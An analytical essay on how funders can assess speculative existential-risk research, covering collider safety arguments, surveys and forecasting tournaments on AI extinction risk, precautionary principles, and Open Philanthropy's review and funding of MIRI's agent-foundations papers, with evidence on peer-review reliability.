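A real safety argument of this kind turned out to contain a flaw. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, and that stars survive them. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. But the argument took around 30 steps, and even a 1-in-10,000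 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. That is more than a million times the risk they reported.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if planets often imploded, anyone able to think about the matter would still live on one that had not. They corrected for this and got a lower estimate of the risk than before, under one in a trillion a year. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook flaws, but this flaw turned out to be harmless.

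The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it might create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano defended its safety with a series of arguments. Black holes that small should evaporate immediately. If they did not, they could pose a new danger only if they lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. If they could, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

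They still thought the safety argument insufficient. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require a risk below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no basis for such confidence. They wanted experts from outside physics to examine the question. CERN went ahead, and the collider has run since then without causing a catastrophe. That outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in a million.

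The weak point of this analysis is the last number. Keep the reported one in a billion and the 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, and change only the risk that remains if the argument fails:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Nobody can measure the first column, as Ord and his colleagues admit. They answer the complaint that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil by saying that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. A collider is different because people have at least described a mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. The Ord analysis doesn't establish that the collider was dangerous, but it gives a good reason to distrust extremely small probabilities. One example, discussed in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*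 (2017), is the figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano mentioned in a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Allowing for model uncertainty raises a tiny estimate of risk, while the Bayesian adjustment lowers a huge estimate of benefit, but both move the result of a fragile calculation toward a prior belief. The same reasoning would lower an estimate that AI is 99% certain to kill everyone. But there is no widely accepted calculation of the risk from AI to adjust, so the estimate has to depend mostly on the prior belief.

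### Asking AI researchers

Extrapolating from past events works for asteroid risk but fails for AI. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe present technology, and people worry about later technology.

Researchers have therefore asked those who build AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those invited took part. Each respondent received one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

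| Cause of the catastrophe | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes only one way in which AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so the probability given should be no higher than for the first question, but the median answer was twice as high. Wording also affected dates. People asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task gave an answer 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

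Grace and colleagues report these problems themselves, along with a more extreme example. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower after they saw example odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers, since someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. She also responds to the concern that worried people were more likely to take part, noting that the invitation did not mention risk and that the median answer was the same 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought as among everyone else.

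*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression because it asked a different question. It analysed responses from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, who were asked to say in their own words what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the earlier survey, which they criticise for asking researchers to predict things they can't know. Their survey had a lower response rate than the earlier one, 7.6% by their own count and 4% by Grace's.

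The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. A funder can use the first survey to learn whether AI specialists dismiss the danger and the second to learn whether it is their main concern. In the first survey, 70% also wanted society to prioritize safety research more, although respondents did not generally think alignment more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

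The choice of respondents can matter more than the method of asking them. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the first question before the talks began, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. AI specialists know the technology, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

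The surveys also don't measure what a grant decision requires. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that a probability of doom doesn't show how much any intervention would change it. Suppose one researcher thinks AI is 50% likely to kill everyone without safety work, but expects that work to cut the risk to 5%. Another thinks the risk is 5% with or without it. Both will answer 5%, but only the first has a reason to fund the work.

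Carlsmith estimated probabilities for six premises and multiplied them, to avoid relying on a single guess. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects that this hides how unsure people are about each premise, and argues that once the uncertainty is included, the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four premises each have either a 10% or a 90% chance of being true, and nobody knows which. The average for each is 50%, so the product of the averages is about 6%. But the risk is under 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations, and 66% in one.

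Bates writes that means are misleading in such cases, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6%. But 6% is still the right figure in the example for a funder who wants to save the most lives in expectation, since the bad combination is as real a possibility as any other. The spread matters because it makes research that could distinguish the 66% case from the rest much more valuable.

### A tournament for forecasters

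The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by making people argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or other dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading each other. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

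| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from any cause, Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds. Readers of the announcement suggested that the experts were unusual. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out before the end.

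The first results on shorter-term questions weakened the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower figure on the strength of their records. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the AI results surprised both groups. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

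Both groups had also been too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate all technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. More importantly for funders, people's accuracy on these questions barely correlated with how dangerous they thought AI was. The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk is somewhat less credible if it relied on an expectation of slow progress in AI, but the results don't support the experts' 3% either.

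Forecasts made since then have also become outdated quickly. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace expected that AI would take 27 years to become able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's new panel of experts saw a 60% chance of AI solving one of these, or helping substantially, by 2040. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was a major open question in topology, though not a Millennium Prize Problem. A donor who put off funding in 2023 because such abilities seemed decades away would have misjudged the time available.

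### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probability estimates. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can use a reliable physical model, but the unknowns in AI concern future technology and politics. That leaves only personal judgement, which the sceptic can trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

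They then argue that no record could be long enough. One forecaster might always give the true probability of an event, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million danger a 1% chance every time, but the penalty would be tiny because such dangers hardly ever happen. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

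People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty in AI laboratories, but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts put precise numbers on vague fears, and policymakers then respond to the numbers with the same vagueness.

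Much of their case concerns democratic legitimacy. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor justification. They favor policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. But they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. A donor restricts nobody's freedom and needs no public mandate, so only their argument about reliability applies to grants.

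One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase it, and the policies they prefer ought to also work well if the risk is high. In the AI Impacts document, Grace argues more broadly that officials who decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it are already relying on guesses about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

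Grace is right that there is no neutral choice, but a funder's decision reveals less about its beliefs than a stated probability would. A foundation that rejects every proposal on AI may think the danger is negligible, or it may think the danger is serious but the proposals are useless.

### Deciding without a firm figure

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only one star in six, which Lohn calls a *Belief* of 1/6, and allows up to four, a *Plausibility* of 4/6. The difference of 3/6 represents your ignorance about the three unseen sides.

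Two experts who both put the risk from AI at 25% may have very different grounds for it. One may be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. The other may have 0.1% worth of evidence for catastrophe, 0.3% for safety and no idea about the remaining 99.6%. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is on each side. The answers would show a funder where research could reduce the ignorance. They wouldn't determine what to do in the meantime, because a lower bound on the probability (Belief) near zero and an upper bound (Plausibility) near one are compatible with almost any decision.

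The *precautionary principle* is a rule for deciding what to do when the probability of harm is uncertain. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The Rio version could support AI safety research, and the stricter one could support a halt to AI development.

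The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including inaction. Halting AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay medicines that would save millions of people. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers by limiting the principle to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. It is doubtful that AI meets the last condition, because its supporters expect enormous gains. A research grant is easier to defend under these conditions than a halt, though it also means fewer lives saved now if the donor would otherwise have bought bed nets.

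*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a related principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people take a warning seriously. It gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without large statistical trials. One objection is that anyone following this principle would have to give in to Pascal's mugger. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, but this reply depends on the disputed estimates that a precautionary rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

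In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a more mathematical argument about *fat tails* in work on climate change. A probability distribution has a fat tail when the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Weitzman argued that tails are likely to be fat where data are scarce, because nobody can rule out that the true range of outcomes is far wider than it seems.

A simplified example shows the effect. Assume that each halving of income hurts twice as much as the one before, so that a fall to a tenth of today's income costs 9 units of welfare, a fall to a hundredth costs 99, and so on:

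| Income falls to | Welfare lost | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

With the thin tail, the total levels off at about 0.1, and the worst outcomes hardly affect it. With the fat tail, each additional row adds another 0.1, so the expected loss has no limit and society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce it.

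William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this conclusion holds only under special assumptions, in particular that welfare falls without limit as income approaches zero. If extinction is only as bad as a fall to a thousandth of today's income, the total in the example stops at about 0.3, and if it is as bad as a fall to a billionth, at about 0.9. Someone has to choose that floor by judgment, because no data can determine it. The argument he criticized also applies to any poorly understood danger, so a foundation can't use it to decide how to divide its money between AI and engineered pandemics. But it does show that a mild median forecast is a weak reason to ignore the worst cases.

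A funder can sometimes avoid the problem by calculating how probable the danger must be to justify a grant. If we count only people now alive, a $500,000 research grant saves as many expected lives as the same money spent on bed nets when it has a 1-in-66-million chance of preventing extinction. In the invented chain of five conditions at the start, the probabilities of the four conditions after "the danger is real" multiply to 1 in 2,000. The danger then needs a probability of about 1 in 33,000, or 0.003%, for the grant to match bed nets. The superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a hundred times that, so their dispute with the experts would not affect this grant. But if a sceptic makes two of the other conditions each a hundred times less likely, the danger needs a probability of about 30%, well above even the experts' 3%.

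## How can a funder tell whether speculative research is any good?

Two of those other conditions are that the team can do the work and that the work will still be relevant when the danger arises. In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to judge whether MIRI met both. Karnofsky had earlier looked for endorsements and signs of competent management, but this time specialists read the research itself. Open Philanthropy published many of their reviews, along with its reasons for the grant that followed.

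### What the reviewers read

The work belonged to the "highly reliable agent designs" programme. MIRI wanted to learn how to design an AI that reasons well and reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

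Four of the five pieces under review dealt with *logical uncertainty*. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, so a sensible gambler would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already determines the digit, even if the gambler lacks the time to calculate it. MIRI wanted a theory that allows the gambler's probabilities but keeps them consistent with logic, for instance by requiring all ten to add up to 1. Its researchers argued that any AGI will have to reason about calculations it cannot finish, and that designers who don't understand how it does so will struggle to make it safe.

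The remaining paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned programs that reason about their own successors. For example, an operating system might be allowed to rewrite its own code but never to overwrite a certain file. Before it installs a new version, it should prove that the new version and every later one will obey that rule. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot trust every proof its system produces. Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL, a proof-checking language, to work around this limit for a limited number of generations, each of which requires a stronger mathematical assumption.

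### How the review worked

MIRI picked the five pieces from its previous 18 months of work. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, to gauge what further hires might contribute. Four technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, split four of the papers between them, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. The fifth piece, a result called *logical induction*, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

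The outside reviewers judged whether the arguments were sound, the results new and the mathematics hard. The advisers judged how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more papers like them would make AI safer. This division was sensible because a professor who dismisses AI risk can still find a mistake in a proof.

Both groups found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially better. They generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems was crucial, and they agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

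MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, which makes the comparison with a student look worse. But the five pieces were a sample of its output, and the sample overrepresented work by its least experienced staff. MIRI also thought another of its papers would have impressed the reviewers more.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an outside review of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. But nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One adviser thought the paper about as promising as other speculative safety research. Another thought it less promising than usual, because future AI systems probably wouldn't work by proving theorems.

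A paper on predicting the results of ever longer calculations did worse. One outside reviewer thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write up a correct proof in a month or two. Another thought any competent graduate student could derive them in "a day or two". The reviewers also disagreed about how new the problem was. The second knew of no other paper on unlimited delays in feedback, but the first listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and pointed out that a theorem in one of them already covered unlimited delays.

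### A prediction of bad reviews

Before the outside reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI what it expected the reviewers to say and which verdicts would be informative. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the answers. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had estimated the chance of each verdict from an outside reviewer:

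| Subject of the paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent probabilities for logical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unexcited |
| Predicting ever longer calculations | 8% | 57% | 35% | Critical |
| Approximate predictions (unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Programs that trust their successors | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed by the technical work |

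Open Philanthropy reported a broader version of the forecast, in which MIRI said that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If that is right, a good review is much stronger evidence than a bad one. Suppose that a funder gives MIRI a 30% chance of having made real progress, and that a reviewer will give a good review 20% of the time if MIRI has made progress and 5% of the time if it has not. One bad review lowers the estimate only to 27%, but one good review raises it to 63%. Bad reviews still add up if the reviewers judge independently, and four of them would lower the estimate to 18%.

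But a group with no real results could say the same thing, just as it could plead secrecy, so the claim needs testing. The reviews partly tested it. Soares expected most reviewers not to understand Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and gave it only a 10% chance of a good review, but a specialist with the right background saw its merits without months of discussion. This is some evidence that outsiders can recognise good work from MIRI, but it is weakened by the fact that MIRI had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's contribution to theorem-proving software, an established field with its own standards.

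Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several gaps in the main proof of the paper on long calculations, but suspected that the authors could repair them with considerable effort. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. He correctly predicted other complaints, such as that this paper ignored obvious simplifications from the field. Predicting an objection shows that a researcher understands the critics, but the critics may still be right.

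Yudkowsky thought reviewers might undervalue the work because he expected the safety techniques that eventually work to have very simple cores, which would make a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem think, "Oh I could have thought of that". His example was *utility indifference*, an attempt to design an AI that has no preference about whether people use its off switch. The first proposal failed completely, but he thought it still helped by turning a vague worry into a problem that other researchers could see was unsolved. He also said that when one of MIRI's own solutions looks hard, its researchers are probably still "flailing around".

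If Yudkowsky is right, the time a graduate student would need to derive a result is the wrong measure of its value. But simplicity isn't evidence of value either, because most simple ideas don't solve anything. A funder would have to see whether other researchers take up the newly stated problem, which takes years.

Beckstead had invited MIRI to suggest a better way of checking its progress, and Open Philanthropy found no compelling alternative to the reviews and conversations it was already using. Funders should keep inviting such suggestions. An applicant who says expert review can't detect progress should name some other observation that would show it.

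### Half a million dollars for doubtful research

Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against that because of the review, but still granted $500,000 for one year.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI mainly because it was unsure of its own assessment of the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, outside support could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people working on AI safety and more varied approaches, including some researchers who looked for ways the standard methods might fail. MIRI had just started a second research agenda, closer to mainstream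 machine learning, which might turn out better.

The advisers and staff also agreed that MIRI deserved some support for explaining the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Paying for past work can encourage other people to take up neglected problems, and compensating applicants for their time makes them more willing to undergo a thorough review. But neither payment is evidence that the next paper will be useful, so a funder should keep these sums separate from its estimate of the research's value.

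Funding research for the sake of diversity also had a drawback. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. A grant that brings in unusual researchers would shrink the field if it discouraged a larger number of conventional ones.

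Open Philanthropy admitted that it could have defended any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount similar to what it expected to give strong academics, though not the strongest, because it thought this best signalled its attitude.

*Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* explains another donor's decision to give to MIRI for the first time. It partly agrees with the review but is more positive about the research. One reason for the donation was that the distribution of work and opportunities in AI safety had changed, so the decision depended on neglectedness as well as quality.

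### The renewal

MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. But it pointed out that the two papers reviewers had thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. One paper gave probabilities that were consistent with the logical links between statements, and the other gave probabilities that matched patterns in the data, such as the roughly equal frequency of each digit in pi. Soares thought neither was compelling alone. He was interested because the obvious ways of doing the two things did not fit together. Logical induction was a more general method that did both.

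In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget each year. It had planned to reassess the research after two years and to stop funding it unless the case became stronger. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for acting sooner.

The more important reason was a very positive review of logical induction from an outstanding machine-learning researcher who was also interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was as excited. Its technical advisers still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had since made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

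In the earlier example, one impressed reviewer could reasonably outweigh several unimpressed ones, but the funder must count everyone it asked. An impressed reviewer who comes after four unimpressed ones raises the chance of real progress from 18% to 46%. After ten unimpressed reviewers, the chance reaches only 24%. A funder that keeps asking until it finds an impressed reviewer, and counts only that opinion, will think the chance is 63%. The safest course is to decide beforehand how many reviewers to ask and to record every answer.

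The worry about endorsement is unrelated to the quality of the research. It was still legitimate, since other donors watch a large foundation's decisions, but Open Philanthropy could have reduced it by stating its doubts, as it did in both years. When a funder uses the size of a grant to express an opinion as well as to pay for work, the applicant may receive the wrong amount for the work.

### What reviewers do with unusual ideas

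MIRI's supporters could argue that reviewers always mark down unfamiliar research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real competition for medical grants at an American university. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, from a pool of 150 short ones, on a ten-point scale, for a total of 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities, and evaluators worked alone.

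Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The nearest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the farthest did, a large difference given that scores typically varied by only 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Evaluators were assigned at random, so closeness itself probably lowered the scores. Ranking the proposals by their nearest experts' scores, instead of by the average of all 15 evaluators, moved the typical proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

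Boudreau and colleagues think the experts closest to a proposal's subject notice more, mostly flaws. The scores don't fit the theory that experts protect their own territory, because such experts would have marked down especially close or competing proposals the most, and they did not.

Very novel proposals also scored worse, though a little novelty raised the score. The penalty for the most novel fifth of proposals was about as large as the effect of expertise. In an earlier version of the study, summarised by Innovation Growth Lab, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

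The novelty result is weaker evidence of bias than the expertise result. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so they compared similar proposals, using 689 of the scores. They could not rule out that very novel projects really are worse on average. A funder can correct for expertise by comparing each reviewer's score with the scores that reviewers with equally close expertise gave other proposals. Adding a point for novelty would be a mistake, because it would give applicants a reason to make ordinary work look strange.

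MIRI's reviews fit this pattern only in part. Specialists in online learning judged the paper closest to their field harshly, as expected from the study. But the theorem-proving specialist was the most impressed outside reviewer, and Christiano, the adviser closest to the alignment problem, was the most hopeful. In a small field, people close to a subject may share its assumptions as well as its technical knowledge.

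### How much do reviewers agree?

Two unbiased reviewers are still a small sample. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, while researchers often call 0.75 good.

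Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At the lowest and highest Norwegian figures, this gives:

| Reviews per application | Lowest funder | Highest funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Most of MIRI's papers had two outside reviewers and two advisers. If their judgements were as noisy as the Norwegian ones, the average score would have been well short of the usual standard of reliability. Open Philanthropy's long discussions may have made the scores more reliable, but its advisers talked to each other, so their final opinions were less independent than the formula assumes.

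Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked experts disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, though they had expected the experts to agree more. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few of them would do little to reduce disagreement. Clearer criteria might help somewhat more.

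Some other studies found even less agreement. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree at all about which were better. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good ones. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assess a large European fellowship programme.

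Reviewers also agree less about strong proposals than about weak ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the weaker cases but only 33–35% of the strongest. Chance may explain part of that gap, because when most applications fall below the funding line, even careless reviewers will often agree to reject one. Still, the gap suggests that review is better at removing bad proposals than at ranking good ones.

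Reviewers who agree with one another could also all be wrong. The trial report *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a survey of the evidence that found peer review to be "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". That survey covered ordinary science, where later results can at least show that a prediction was wrong.

### Drawing lots and funding people

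If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank strong ones, a funder could use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers remove the proposals that fall below a minimum standard and the funder draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for small grants meant for unusual ideas, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany later tried a version. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed 126 applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grant.

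Acceptance of lotteries doesn't show that they pick better research. Their clearest advantage is that funders can find out what a grant achieves by comparing winners with losers, because only chance separates the two groups. Without a lottery, that comparison is much harder. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* could study only the 227 applications that had won funding, out of 2,063, because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

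A lottery suits existential risk research less well. The field has had few applicants with large, distinctive programmes, so funders would learn little from a draw between two of them, and researchers would still need a way to measure success. A lottery could also select a project that might speed up dangerous AI. Reviewers would have to set the minimum standard high enough to exclude such projects, which is one of the judgements they find hardest.

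A funder could also choose people and leave them alone for longer. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. The Hughes institute supports people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while NIH grants are shorter and tied to specific results. The Hughes scientists published highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer subjects.

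The institute did not choose its scientists at random, so part of the difference may come from its skill in picking them or from its more generous support. Its scientists, like the engineers at Bell Labs, could also learn from failed experiments, so the study is better evidence for being patient with early failure than for funding research without any tests.

### Research that doesn't fit the usual methods

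The philosophers Adrian Currie and Shahar Avin argue that different problems require different methods, and that a scientific community can prefer a method that doesn't suit the problem. In their computer models, this preference can make the community less efficient, but it can also help by preserving a variety of evidence. In a related argument, Currie thinks that research on existential risk needs creative work far from established ideas, while the career incentives of ordinary science reward smaller, safer steps.

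A medical panel may expect a controlled experiment, but nobody can run one on human extinction. Researchers have to combine historical comparisons, formal models, forecasts and imagined scenarios, each of which looks weak to a reviewer who expects one decisive test. On this view, a funder should ask whether a method is the best available for its question before comparing it with the standards of another field.

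MIRI made a similar argument about its own choice of problems. Soares wrote that it looked for questions that don't suit existing academic fields, hoping that some are important and only seem hard because the usual tools don't fit them. This is a good reason to expect lukewarm reviews, but the work still has to meet standards. A formal model of an AI should have correct proofs, and its authors should be able to say which features of a real system it leaves out.

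One adviser applied that kind of standard to the paper on logical statements. The paper guarantees good reasoning given unlimited time. The adviser pointed out that a real system acts after a limited time, and that until then the guarantee would allow it to treat an unproved statement as certain. A system that misses some patterns but estimates its own uncertainty accurately could be safer. The adviser accepted MIRI's method and questioned whether the result would help with MIRI's own aim, which makes the objection more useful than a complaint that the subject is odd.

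### Substitutes for feedback

When a funder can't observe whether research reduces the risk, it can look for smaller tests that the research might fail. For example, it can ask for intermediate predictions. Soares's forecasts were unusually open, but they mostly concerned what reviewers would say, and predictions about the research would have been more informative. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper suggested applying the method to a specific self-updating program and showing a benefit that expert programmers would understand. Soares replied that Kumar was leading a follow-up project funded by the Future of Life Institute, but that progress was slow because HOL itself needed work. A funder could have asked for the probability that a working example would exist in two years, and made part of a staged grant depend on that example.

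A second test is whether results are useful elsewhere. One adviser gave the example of *Q-learning*, a common way to train AI by trial and error, which tends to overestimate future rewards. Double Q-learning corrected this form of overconfidence, which could matter for safety, and improved the performance of modern systems in a way anyone could measure.

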